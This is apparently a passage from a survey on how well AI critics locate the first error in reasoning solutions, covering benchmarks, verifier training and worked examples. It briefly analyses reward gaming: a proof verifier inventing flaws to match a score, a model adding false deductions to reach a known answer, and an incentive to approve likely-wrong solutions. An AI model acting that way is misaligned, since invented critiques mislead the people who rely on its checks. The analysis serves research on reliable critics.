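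The results in *RealCritic* show why a critic might skip the critique and answer the question from scratch. Half of the solutions are already correct, so a critic that changed nothing would score about 50%. Averaged over eight sets of problems, GPT-4o scored 55.1% when it critiqued and corrected other models' solutions and 58.6% when it answered the same questions directly. Four of the six models did better from scratch, and the exceptions were o1-mini and Mistral Large.

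One partial remedy would be to count corrections only on problems the critic can't solve alone, since a critic that fixes a solution there has probably used the solution's correct steps. Another would be to require the correction to keep every step before the error, as the critics in SCRIT's training data were told to do.

A correction that reaches the right answer may not fix the error. Srivatsa and colleagues gave models the reference solution and asked them to rewrite a faulty solution with as few changes as possible. Qwen2.5-72B-Math sometimes left the wrong step unchanged, then added more false deductions so that the last line matched the reference. In the example they print, it gives several contradictory values for *x*. It could do the same step correctly when it solved the problem by itself. A critic in SCRIT or *RealCritic* doesn't see the reference solution, but one that has memorised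 the answer could also use false deductions to reach it.

The case for checking more than the verdict is still strong. *RealCritic* includes a review of critiques from CriticBench, an older benchmark that counts a critique as good if it correctly calls the solution right or wrong. Human reviewers judged 32% of the critiques with a correct verdict to be of low quality, compared with 22% of those with a wrong verdict, so in this sample a correct verdict was no sign of a good critique. A step number is harder to guess than a verdict, so the share of low-quality critiques should be lower than 32% among those that locate the error correctly.

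### Checking whether the complaint is true

A third approach is to train another model to check the critic's complaints. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, did this for a critic of mathematical proofs, which they call a verifier. The verifier reads a proof, lists the problems it finds, and gives a score *s*′ of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, or 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Mathematicians had scored a sample of proofs on the same scale. The team trained the verifier by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts and the training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. The reward depended on how close the verifier came to the mathematicians' score *s*:

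*R*(score) = 1 - |*s*′ - *s*|

The verifier also had to use the right format, but the reward didn't depend on whether the problems it listed were real. If a proof deserved a 0, the verifier could invent a flaw, give the proof a 0 and get the full reward.

The team therefore had mathematicians mark the verifier's critiques and trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to predict their marks. The meta-verifier reads the problem, the proof and the critique, then judges whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the score. Its mark became a third factor in the verifier's reward:

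*R* = *R*(format) · *R*(score) · *R*(meta)

Because the factors multiply, a correct score supported by an invented flaw now receives little or no reward. After retraining, the average quality of the verifier's critiques on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate.

The improvement is hard to interpret because the meta-verifier supplied those quality marks. The team had just trained the verifier to score well with the meta-verifier, so the marks would have gone up even if the verifier had only learned what the meta-verifier tends to accept. Having mathematicians mark a fresh set of critiques would show how much of the gain was real.

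A second checker has one advantage over an ordinary model grader. Shao and colleagues observe that confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one. Even someone who would have read past the error can verify the claim "step 4 adds a share of guests to a number of bags" in a few seconds. A first-error label would make the job easier still, because the checker would examine only critiques that had named the right step and would only have to decide whether the stated objection to that step is true, though some circularity would remain.

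### When the location is enough

None of this matters if all anyone needs is the location. Tyen and colleagues tested whether a model could repair a solution when it was told only where the first error was. They used PaLM 2's own solutions from BIG-Bench Mistake and took the true location from the label:

1. The program kept every step before the labelled one and deleted the rest.
2. PaLM 2 wrote that step again, this time with some randomness in its choice of words. It received the original prompt and the steps that had been kept, with no description of the error and no sign that anything had gone wrong.
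3. Since the new step was often identical to the old one, the program took up to eight versions and used one that differed.
4. PaLM 2 then wrote the remaining steps in the usual way.

Some solutions would improve just from a second attempt. To measure this, the team repeated the experiment with a randomly chosen step instead of the labelled one. The table gives the shares of wrong answers that became right and of right answers that became wrong.

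| Task | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers lost, true location | Right answers lost, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

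Retrying from the true location of the error fixed 7 to 24 percentage points more of the wrong answers than retrying from a random location, and roughly doubled the success rate on most tasks. This is good evidence that a step number alone is useful. PaLM 2 could evidently do many of these steps correctly but had made mistakes, so another try from the right place was enough.

Error locations can be useful even when some of them are wrong. Tyen and colleagues simulated error-finders of different accuracies by replacing some of the true locations with wrong ones. On most tasks, once about 60–70% of the locations were correct, the share of wrong answers fixed exceeded the share of right answers made wrong.

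But on every task, over half of the wrong answers stayed wrong, and on arithmetic and bracket matching about four in five did. The team didn't test whether an explanation would have corrected more of them. An explanation seems likely to help most when the error comes from a misconception rather than a slip, because a model without the right formula will probably write another wrong one.

The losses can outweigh the gains when a model is usually right. If PaLM 2 had started with 50% of its answers correct on the shuffled-objects task, repair would have raised this to 68.6%. If it had started at 99%, repair would have lowered it to 92.8%. The second figure is rough because the test included only 45 right answers on most tasks, and in practice only right answers with a mistake somewhere in the working are at risk.

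### What a person needs from a critique

If step 4 is a paragraph with six claims, a reader who is told only that the step is wrong doesn't know which claim is supposed to be false, whether the conclusion depends on it, or how to correct it. If the reader can't find anything wrong, they can't tell whether the label is a false alarm or the error is too subtle for them to see.

Gu, Tafjord and Clark (2023), in *Digital Socrates*, set out what a fuller critique should contain. Their critics review the explanations that models give for answers to science and common-sense questions, and they report five things about the most serious flaw. For Christina's gift bags, the parts might look like this:

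- a statement of the flaw that makes sense on its own: the solution adds a share of guests to a number of bags;
- its category, from a list of eight: incorrect reasoning;
- general advice that addresses the likely misconception without giving away the answer: before adding two quantities, check that they count the same thing;
- a specific suggestion for this problem: the 0.75 already allows for absent guests, so 12 bags is the final number;
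- a score from 0 to 5 for the whole explanation.

First-error scoring tests only whether the critic locates the flaw, which is part of the first item. A student would learn most from the third item, and someone repairing the solution would want the fourth.

A wrong explanation can harm a person more than no explanation. It would have done no harm in Tyen and colleagues' experiment, because the program used only the step number. A student who read Claude's critique would correctly learn that the mistake was in step 4, but would come away with a new misunderstanding about why. The correct location might even make the wrong explanation more convincing.

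A critic's reasons matter most when the problem is too hard for the reader. Given only a step number, Zheng and colleagues' annotators would still have had to do much of the work of checking an Olympiad solution. A reason gives the reader a specific claim, which they may be able to check even if they could never have found the error themselves. An expert deciding whether to trust a critic on such a problem therefore depends on the critic's reason, which first-error scoring does not measure.

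### Training a critic on the labels

First-error labels can also provide a reward. A critic gets 1 if it names the labelled step or correctly returns -1, and 0 otherwise. Scoring is automatic and takes little compute.

The reward doesn't depend on the critic's reason, and neither did Shao and colleagues' first reward. Theirs was for matching a proof score rather than a step number, so the results don't transfer directly, but rewarding the step number is probably safer. A verifier can correctly give a bad proof a 0 without finding the real flaw, and make one up. To match a step number, it has to find the right step among perhaps ten, and for a model that reasons before it answers, sound reasoning is the most reliable way to do that. Even with the proof-score reward, the verifier's critiques averaged 0.85 before the team added the meta-verifier. This suggests that rewarding a correct result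 indirectly improves the reasons, though some can still be bad.

An index reward has another effect that is easier to overlook. Suppose a critic thinks a solution has an error with probability *p*, and that if there is one, its best guess at the location is right with probability *q*. It expects a reward of *pq* for naming that step and 1 - *p* for returning -1. Naming the step pays only if

*p* > 1 / (1 + *q*)

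If *q* is one half, the critic should report an error only when it is more than two-thirds sure that one exists. A critic that is 60% sure has an expected score of 0.3 for naming a step and 0.4 for approving the solution. Training that worked perfectly would therefore teach it to approve some solutions that it considers probably wrong, because it is unsure where the mistake is. Those are the solutions that most need a warning. Giving half credit for flagging an erroneous solution at the wrong step would fix this example by raising the expected score for naming a step to 0.45.

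Zeng and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama 2 shows that a trained critic can be better at locating errors than explaining them. It named the right step about as often as Claude 2 but gave the right reason far less often. The team trained it to imitate written examples rather than with a reward. GPT-4 planted an error in about 5,000 correct grade-school solutions and wrote an analysis of each. The examples included reasons, and experts who checked a sample found over 90% of them accurate. The critic still named the right step in only 20.79% of the erroneous test solutions and gave the right reason in only 6.29%. It also rejected about two-thirds of the correct solutions, so many of the steps it got right were probably lucky guesses. The team reports no score for the same model before training, so its reasons may have been even worse then.

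Training on reasons can work better than this. Ai and colleagues fine-tuned InternVL2.5-8B, a small open model, on 173,354 critiques that gave a verdict, a type of error and an explanation for each step. Its accuracy at judging whether steps were correct rose from 25.58% to 84.50%, and at identifying the type of error from 6.77% to 45.39%. After training, it almost exactly matched GPT-4o on both measures. GPT-4o had produced most of the training labels, so the small model may well have learned its mistakes too.

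Tang and colleagues trained SCRIT without first-error labels. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was given a correct solution to each problem and wrote critiques, then checked the corrected solution in each critique. The team kept only the critiques whose corrections the model judged entirely sound, about half of the 665,000 cases. Some of the discarded critiques noticed an error without finding it. They approved every intermediate step, then rejected the last one because the answer didn't match.

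In a smaller trial with 10,000 training examples, leaving out this filter lowered the critic's score for identifying errors from 40.2 to 37.2. The score also required a working correction, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from failing to find the wrong step. The filter kept 91.8% of the critiques for GSM8K but only 27.1% of those for the harder Olympiad problems. A critic trained this way therefore gets relatively few examples of how to explain the errors that are hardest to understand.

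## What happens when a solution has more than one error?

The 158 erroneous solutions in Hard2Verify contain 780 wrong steps, almost five each on average. A first-error label marks only one wrong step per solution, so it would leave out about four-fifths of the wrong steps. Many of the omitted steps are consequences of an earlier mistake, but others are separate mistakes, and a critic gets the same score whether or not it finds them.

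### Why most datasets stop at the first error

An annotator who stops at the first error can skip the rest of the solution and doesn't have to decide whether a later step is wrong if it follows logically from a false value.

Lightman and colleagues also labeled only up to the first error so that they could fairly compare a reward model trained on step labels with one trained only on whether whole solutions were right. For a correct solution, both kinds of label show that every step is correct. For a wrong one, both show that there is at least one mistake, and the step labels also show where the first one is. Labels on later steps would have given the step-trained model an even larger advantage. This matters for comparing training methods, but it doesn't justify testing critics on the first error alone.

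Their argument about labeling effort carries over better, because when there is no final answer to check, judging a solution already means looking for its first mistake. This assumes that people read in order, though. A reader who notices an absurd result in step 9 can reject the solution at once, but has to go back to find where it first went wrong.

A first-error label takes little work to produce, partly because it contains so little information. A ten-step solution has only 11 possible first-error labels, compared with 1,024 ways of marking each step right or wrong.

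Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, train a model on corrections to its own failed solutions, correcting only the first error in each. They reason that a failed solution can't succeed until that error is fixed, and that later errors often result from the first and may disappear once it is corrected. This makes sense if the model will rewrite everything after the correction, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know everything wrong with a finished proof.

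### A solution with two separate errors

In an invented problem, a gardener wants to fence and turf a garden that measures 12 by 8 metres. Fencing costs $5 a metre, turf costs $3 a square metre with a 10% discount, and delivery is $30. A model works out the total cost:

- Step 1: the area is 12 × 8 = 96 square metres.
- Step 2: the fence costs (12 + 8) × $5 = $100.
- Step 3: the turf costs 96 × $3 = $288 before the discount.
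- Step 4: the discount is 10% of $288, which is $2.88.
- Step 5: delivery adds $30.
- Step 6: the total is $100 + $288 - $2.88 + $30 = $415.12.

Step 2 counts only two sides of the garden when pricing the fence, which should cost $200. Step 4 puts the decimal point in the wrong place in the discount, which should be $28.80. Neither mistake depends on the other. Step 6 adds up correctly but uses both wrong figures, so it is a *carried-forward error*, a step that reasons validly from an earlier wrong result. The right total is $489.20.

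The first-error label is step 2. The table shows how four critics score against that label and against two possible sets of labels for every step. Strict labels mark steps 2, 4 and 6 as wrong. Premise-based labels mark step 6 as correct because it follows from the figures it was given. The last two columns show balanced F1 over steps, which is the harmonic mean of the share of wrong steps flagged and the share of correct steps passed.

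| Critic | Steps flagged | First-error score | All steps, strict | All steps, premise-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds only the first error | 2 | Hit | 50% | 67% |
| Finds only the second error | 4 | Miss | 50% | 67% |
| Finds both errors | 2, 4 | Hit | 80% | 100% |
| Finds the first, with two false alarms | 2, 3, 5 | Hit | 33% | 50% |

Three of the critics get the same first-error score, although one of them found every error and another was wrong about two of the three steps it flagged. The critic that found only the decimal slip scores no better than one that approved the whole solution, even though correcting only step 2 would still give a wrong answer, $515.12.

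The false alarms here don't affect the score because they come after step 2. A false alarm on step 1 would have turned the hit into a miss.

The first-error score partly makes up for this over a whole benchmark. A critic that often raises false alarms will also do so on error-free solutions, which lowers its balanced F1. A critic that can't recognise a misplaced decimal point will lose credit on other solutions where that is the first error. The score is therefore a reasonable guide to general ability as long as later errors resemble first errors. It doesn't measure whether a critic keeps checking carefully after it finds an error.

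### Labelling every step

The labels that Pandit and colleagues collected for Hard2Verify are strict, so a step that builds on an earlier mistake also counts as wrong. One early mistake can therefore produce many wrong steps, and a critic can score well even if it misses the first one and flags only those that follow.

Suppose the first error in a ten-step solution is in step 4 and every later step depends on it. A critic that accepts step 4 but rejects steps 5 to 10 catches six of the seven wrong steps and accepts all three correct ones. Its balanced F1 over steps is 92%, but it gets no credit for finding the first error. If the labels were premise-based and steps 5 to 10 were valid deductions, its balanced F1 would be 0%, because it would have missed the only error.

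Scores over all steps and scores for finding the first error can rank checkers differently. On Hard2Verify, the process reward model UniversalPRM-7B has a balanced F1 of 60.27 over all steps, compared with 35.50 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. On finding the first error, the order is reversed, with 25.97 for UniversalPRM and 37.28 for the Qwen model. Someone who used the all-steps scores to choose between them for finding where a proof first goes wrong would pick the worse model.

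Even the best critics score lower on finding the first error than on judging all steps. GPT-5 falls from 85.83 to 69.72, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 83.09 to 52.46. Part of the drop comes from the scoring method, since a coin toss on each step would score about 50 over all steps, while the best blind guess at the first error would score about 12.

Premise-based labels need more information. For each step, someone has to record which earlier steps it relies on and judge whether it follows from them. Only steps that introduce a mistake are marked wrong. In the garden solution, those are steps 2 and 4, because step 6 relies on steps 2 to 5 and follows from them. A program can turn premise-based labels into strict labels by marking every step that is invalid or relies on a marked step. It can't do the reverse, because strict labels don't distinguish a new mistake from an inherited one.

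If step 6 had used $200 for the fence without noting the change, its figure would have been right for the problem but would have contradicted step 2. A strict annotator could accept that part of the step because it doesn't derive from the mistake, but an annotator judging it against its premises would have to reject it.

Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) built a checking method, premise-augmented reasoning chains (PARC), that links steps to their premises. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* includes PARC as a baseline on the 400 grade-school solutions in ProcessBench. Compared with asking a model a single question about the whole solution, PARC raised the share of first errors located from 45.9% to 58.0% for Qwen2.5-32B, but lowered it from 68.6% to 63.8% for Llama-3.3-70B. Of the other two models, one improved and one got worse. The single-question figures came from ProcessBench's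 leaderboard, so the set-ups may differ in other ways. Since the labels stop at the first error, this test leaves out the later steps, where knowing the premises should help most.

Ai and colleagues rejected first-error labels for ProJudge because models' solutions often contain several errors of different kinds. The solutions average 20.8 steps, and the longest has 470. The average number of wrong steps is 6.6, apparently counting only solutions with errors, and the maximum is 226. The average number of error types is only 1.5, so many of the wrong steps probably repeat or follow from the same mistake.

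Labeling errors by type would distinguish the critics in the garden example better than a step number does. Step 2 would be a reasoning error and step 4 a numerical one, so a critic that found only one of them would lose credit for the type it missed. But ProJudge's main score is accuracy over individual steps, which gives long solutions more weight. The 470-step solution counts as much as 22 solutions of average length, so a critic that judged it badly could lose more than it gained on all 22.

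A benchmark can also report both scores. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *MPBench*, tested models on solutions to problems with images, once on finding the first error and once on finding all of them:

| Model | First error | All errors |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 9.1 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o | 51.2 | 74.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.8 | 74.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 24.8 | 65.2 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 55.3 | 28.2 |

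On a scale where random answers score 0 and perfect ones 100, GPT-4o scores about 46 for finding the first error and 49 for finding all the errors. Its unadjusted scores are much further apart, mostly because random answers score higher on the all-errors task. The exception is InternVL2.5-38B, which has the highest score of the 12 models for first errors and the lowest for all errors, well below random answers.

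One of InternVL's two figures may be a misprint, because their average is about 41.8 but is printed as 38.9, while the averages for all the other models are correct. If either figure were changed to match the printed average, InternVL would still be far better at finding first errors than at finding all of them, so a first-error score alone would have been misleading. However, GPT-4o inserted the errors into correct solutions, and planted errors in the same solution may not be related to each other the way a model's own mistakes are.

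### Errors that the solution repairs

Models that reason at length often write a false claim, check it a few lines later and correct it. Anyone who labels such a solution has to decide whether the false claim still counts as an error.

Under the rules that Yeadon and colleagues used, an error counts as the first error even if the solution later corrects it. One of their physics questions concerned the *Choi rank* of a quantum channel, which is the rank of a matrix that describes the channel. The model's solution incorrectly gave a certain Choi rank as 1. Several steps later, it calculated the matrix and its rank, *d*, and then reached the correct bound. The label is still the step with the false claim, although the final argument doesn't depend on that claim.

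Among the solutions that reached a correct answer despite an error, critics without the reference answer flagged the eight with an exploratory or repaired error 45% of the time on average. They flagged solutions with a harmless calculation slip 57% of the time and the two with a real failure in the argument 88% of the time, though two solutions are too few to establish a pattern. The critics had instructions to report an error even if the solution later repaired it, so the scoring correctly counts an unflagged error as a miss, even though it would be natural for critics to focus less on harmless errors.

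Counting those eight solutions as clean would have lowered the number of erroneous solutions only from 107 to 99, but the effect could be larger elsewhere. Yeadon and colleagues asked for tidy, numbered solutions, which probably contain fewer false starts than a model's raw reasoning. They also sorted errors by consequence only for solutions with correct answers, so in some of the 83 solutions with wrong answers, the labeled error may have been repaired and a later one may have made the answer wrong.

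Most PRM800K labelers stopped at the first negative step, so the labels can't show which mistakes the model would have gone on to repair.

Yang and colleagues look instead for the first *critical error*, a factual error or logical fallacy that disrupts the current line of reasoning and that the solution does not later correct or dispute. Their prompt gives "Wait, but let me double-check this claim" as an example of a remark that may signal a recovery. A model applies these rules, using a reference solution for comparison, so the error locations it gives are less reliable than expert labels.

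The definition suits long reasoning. When Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled the first errors that derailed solutions, it put more than 60% of them after step 50, whereas first errors in ProcessBench often come within the first few steps. Those solutions are much longer than ProcessBench's, which explains part of the difference, but skipping repaired errors also moves the label later. A critic that reported every false claim would score badly on such labels because the first error it reported would often come before the labeled one, while a critic that reported only unrecovered errors would lose credit under Yeadon and colleagues' rules.

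Yang and colleagues also tested how much it helps to fix the critical error. They took 334 Olympiad-level problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, had failed to solve in 128 attempts. The model then had 32 attempts at each problem from several starting points:

| Where the model started | Problems solved at least once | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| From the beginning | 40 | 0.098% |
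| Just before the critical error | 31 | 0.073% |
| Just after the critical error, left in place | 29 | 0.071% |
| After a corrected step, written without a reference solution | 47 | 0.171% |
| After a corrected step, written with a reference solution | 80 | 1.56% |

Restarting just before the error hardly helped, and solved fewer problems than starting over. Restarting from the right place had helped PaLM 2 far more in Tyen and colleagues' experiment, but Qwen3-4B-Instruct was working on problems beyond its ability, so it needed to be given what to write instead.

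The best result in the table also overstates the value of removing the error, because the prompt asks for a corrected step that sketches what to do next. The corrected step therefore includes a hint as well as a repair. Even with the hint, more than 98% of the attempts failed. On problems this hard, a solution that gets past its first critical error usually runs into another obstacle, and a label that marks only the first error doesn't record it.

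### The first, the visible and the decisive error

Suppose a solution calculates the speed of a train that travels 60 km in 50 minutes. Step 2 wrongly gives the time as 40 minutes, and step 4 corrects it. Step 5 converts the distance to 60,000 metres but labels it as 60,000 kilometres. Steps 6 and 7 are sound, and step 8 gives a speed of 72,000 km/h.

The first wrong step is step 2. Step 5 contains both the first unrecovered error and the *decisive* error, the one most responsible for the wrong answer. Most readers wouldn't notice a problem until step 8. A critic that answers 8 has found a real problem, but it is a symptom of the earlier mistake.

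*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* is about this gap between where an error starts and where it shows. A checker that reads forward and asks only whether each step follows from the previous ones may accept a plausible mistake and then reject one of its consequences. The paper's method, PRO, uses later steps as evidence about earlier ones. It needs no training, and a language model does all the checking:

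1. For each step, the model judges whether the problem and the earlier steps support it, and whether it gives a valid basis for the next step.
2. If a step passes the first check but fails the second, the model splits that step and the next into smaller pieces and checks them again.
3. The earliest step that still fails marks where the error becomes visible.
4. The model lists up to five steps where the error may have started, including the visible one. It rewrites each and checks whether the inconsistency goes away.
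5. It uses these results to choose the step where the error began.

The paper compares PRO with Graph of Verification (GoV), which only checks forward. The tests use ProcessBench's grade-school solutions and 450 medical solutions, half of which have a planted error. Each cell lists GoV's result first, then PRO's.

| Model doing the checking | Grade school: errors located | Grade school: clean passed | Medical: errors located | Medical: clean passed |
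|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68.1%, 68.1% | 94.8%, 94.3% | 27.6%, 40.0% | 81.8%, 71.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.0%, 76.8% | 97.4%, 90.7% | 28.9%, 38.2% | 80.4%, 72.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.7%, 80.7% | 95.3%, 95.3% | 33.8%, 42.2% | 59.1%, 48.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.6%, 70.5% | 93.3%, 92.8% | 12.4%, 27.1% | 88.4%, 86.7% |

On the medical solutions, PRO located 8 to 15 percentage points more of the errors but passed fewer clean solutions. Balanced F1 rose by almost 10 points on average. On the grade-school solutions, the average gain was only about 0.6 points, and Qwen2.5-32B did very slightly worse. With Qwen2.5-72B, PRO located 12 more errors than GoV and raised 13 more false alarms.

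The grade-school errors are the only ones in the paper that models made by themselves, so there is little evidence yet that PRO helps much with such errors. But the grade-school solutions are short, so the first visible consequence of an error can't come many steps after it.

In a third test, Llama-3.3-70B checked sums over triangles of numbers, with errors planted in half the solutions. PRO scored slightly below GoV on the smallest triangles, 98.4 to 99.4, but well above it on the largest, 56.5 to 46.6. The paper attributes this change to the growing distance between the error and the point where it shows. That is plausible, but larger triangles also have more steps to check, and the test did not vary the distance separately.

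In one of the medical cases, the question is what is injuring the beta cells, which produce insulin, of a ten-year-old boy with diabetes. Step 2 gives a cause without support, steps 3 and 4 are plausible, and step 5 mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells", though furosemide is a drug that increases urination. GoV blamed step 5, and PRO correctly chose step 2. But the unsupported claim in step 2 doesn't obviously explain why step 5 names the wrong substance. Step 5 may contain a second error, in which case GoV found a real mistake and got no credit for it.

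Knowing the answer can also lead critics to flag a visible later error instead of the first one. When Yeadon and colleagues gave their critics the certified correct answer, the share of erroneous solutions that the critics missed fell from 38% to 17%, but the share flagged at a step after the first error rose from 21% to 35%. The critics may have worked backwards from the wrong conclusion and stopped at the first problem they found, although the experiment doesn't establish this.

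None of these experiments identifies the decisive error. PRO targets the first wrong step, and its rewriting test checks whether nearby steps fit together, not whether the final answer is right. Yang and colleagues checked the answer but corrected only one step per solution. A direct test would correct each wrong step in turn and compare the results. It would also have to specify what happens to the other steps.

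Correcting only one of the two errors in the garden solution still gives a wrong total. The error in step 2 is larger, since it lowers the total by $100, while the one in step 4 raises it by $25.92. If the model instead rewrites everything after the corrected step, fixing step 2 gives it another chance to get the discount right, but fixing step 4 leaves the wrong fence cost in place. This kind of test therefore tends to favour the earliest unrecovered error, even when a later one changed the total more.

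Errors can also cancel. In one physics solution from Yeadon and colleagues, the model put the same wrong factor, which is always 1 or -1, into each of two sums. The answer is the product of the two sums, so the factor squared to 1 and the result was correct. Where the factor was -1, correcting only one sum would have made the answer wrong.

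## How well do models find the first error?

In 2023 even the strongest models were poor at finding the first error in short solutions to simple puzzles. GPT-4 had the best overall result on BIG-Bench Mistake, scoring 52.87% when Tyen and colleagues asked it about one step at a time. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 14.78% with the same method. People with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly on most of the benchmark's first-error labels.

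### Reasoning models

Scores rose sharply with *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. On the same dataset, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, compared several of them with GPT-4. The table shows how often each critic gave exactly the labelled answer:

| Task | GPT-4 | Qwen3-30B Instruct | Qwen3-30B Thinking | gpt-oss-120b | o3 |
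|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 35.0% | 2.8% | 50.8% | 50.7% | 64.3% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3% | 82.9% | 83.8% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| Logical deduction | 40.7% | 57.2% | 76.8% | 78.3% | 82.7% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 44.0% | 76.0% | 76.4% | 90.7% | 91.0% |
| Matching brackets | 17.1% | 15.2% | 38.1% | 73.5% | 88.7% |

GPT-4 averages 39.8% when asked a single question about the whole solution, and OpenAI's o3 averages 83.7%. The two Qwen3 models are the same size, but the one trained to reason does much better than the Instruct model on three tasks and hardly better on the other two. The Instruct model's 2.8% on word sorting is so low that badly formatted replies may explain part of it.

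On arithmetic, o3 may be close to the highest score possible with these labels. If the 17 solutions that have a wrong answer but no labelled error are all mislabelled, a perfect critic would score about 94%.

ProcessBench shows a similar jump. In December 2024, Zheng and colleagues reported an average balanced F1 of 61.9 for GPT-4o and 87.9 for o1-mini, an early reasoning model. The gap was widest on the Olympiad problems. Bigger models usually did better. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 61.2, while the 7B version scored 32.6. Extra training in mathematics did not help, and Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct scored only 45.5.

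ProcessBench has little room left to separate stronger critics. o1-mini already scored 93.2 on the grade-school problems and 82.4 on Omni-MATH, not far below the 94 and 88 that a critic copying one of the experts would get.

### The drop on harder proofs

Hard2Verify, from October 2025, reopened the gap. GPT-5 led with a balanced F1 of 69.7 for finding the first error, followed by gpt-oss-120B at 60.6 and GPT-5-Mini at 60.0. Older checkers that had done respectably on ProcessBench did far worse:

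| Checker | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 58.0 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 52.2 | 18.9 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 8.4 |

The drop in scores from ProcessBench to Hard2Verify can't be attributed to any single cause. Hard2Verify has harder problems, its solutions come from much stronger models, and its annotators marked unsupported claims as errors. The ProcessBench scores for the three Instruct models also use a vote over eight answers, while the Hard2Verify scores use a single answer.

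Pandit and colleagues found that weak critics fail mainly by approving almost every step. The shares below are calculated from their published scores. For the first two columns, critics were asked for the index of the first error, and for the last two, they were asked for a verdict on every step.

| Critic | First errors located | Clean solutions passed | Wrong steps flagged | Correct steps passed |
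|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63% | 79% | 79% | 94% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 49% | 79% | 62% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26% | 81% | 44% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12% | 93% | 14% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 10% | 43% | 15% | 97% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 1% | 98% | 10% | 98% |

All six models pass nearly all the correct steps, so they differ in how many wrong ones they catch. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct is a partial exception because its leniency depends on what it is asked. It approved almost everything when it judged each step, but when it had to give the index of the first wrong step, it reported an error in 24 of the 42 solutions that had none.

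Harder questions also seem to lower models' accuracy at finding the first error more than their accuracy at judging steps in general. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) covers records of AI agents that use tools such as web search. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy over all steps was 2.9 percentage points lower on a harder set of questions than on an easier one, but its accuracy at finding the first error fell by 16.8 points, from 70.0% to 53.2%.

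### Newer models on advanced proofs

Some 2026 models still accept too many invalid proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* includes 888 proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-level problems, and critics had to say whether each proof was valid. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, was more balanced, accepting 78.9% of the valid proofs and rejecting 73.3% of the invalid ones. The paper attributes 94 of GPT-5.5's 95 rejections of valid proofs to excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission as a real gap.

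These are verdicts on whole proofs, so they can't be compared with first-error scores. A second score gives credit only if a model grader with the experts' notes also accepts the critic's reasons and the errors it located. On that score, GPT-5.5's success on invalid proofs falls from 73.3% to 55.1%. The team deliberately kept proofs on which another model gave conflicting verdicts when asked repeatedly, so its proofs are probably harder to judge than a random sample.

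Pandit and colleagues suggest that a critic may need a certain level of problem-solving ability before it can catch errors. Results from *AdvancedMathBench* give this some support. Among eleven models tested on 31 shared problems, those that wrote better proofs tended to reject more bad ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78. But the correlation between proof-writing and balanced F1 was only 0.21, partly because some strong provers rejected too many good proofs.

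This can be consistent with the weak link that Srivatsa and colleagues found between solving a problem and locating an error in it, because the two studies compare different things. Models that are better at math can be better critics on average even if, for any one model, having solved a particular problem is a poor predictor of whether it will find the error there.

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 mini on Hard2Verify. Their method has the model rewrite a proof as small modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The model then checks each module separately and matches the errors it reports to the original steps. They compared this with the usual single prompt, running each method eight times and counting a step as wrong if any run flagged it.

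Both methods found about 90% of the wrong steps, and the modular one raised 28% fewer false alarms per proof. The 90% isn't comparable to GPT-5's 69.7, because it counts every wrong step, not just the first, and because it pools eight runs, which can only add flags.

The same team ran a harder test on 16 research-level proofs written by AI systems, in which expert referees had found 24 errors. A single run of GPT-5.5 with an ordinary prompt found 54% of the errors, and the modular method found 66%. About a quarter of each method's complaints matched none of the referees' errors. A complaint had to describe what was wrong as well as where to count as a match, but GPT-5.5 itself judged the matches.

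### Longer thinking

Giving a critic more time to reason usually helps. When Pandit and colleagues raised the reasoning setting from low to high on Hard2Verify, balanced F1 over all steps rose from 61.5 to 74.6 for gpt-oss-120B and from 59.7 to 70.9 for gpt-oss-20B. GPT-5 also improved, by about 12% of its starting score.

The team had gpt-oss-20B produce up to 16 quick verdicts on each solution and took the majority for each step, but this barely changed the score. The team's explanation is that checking a proof is sequential, so many quick readings don't replace a careful one. That may not hold for every model, since QwQ-32B-Preview gained more than 20 points on ProcessBench when Zheng and colleagues used majority voting.

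The reasoning version of a model is not always the better critic. In *AgentProcessBench*, GPT-5.2-Chat clearly beat the thinking version of GPT-5.2 on two sets of multi-turn tasks.

### Who wrote the solution

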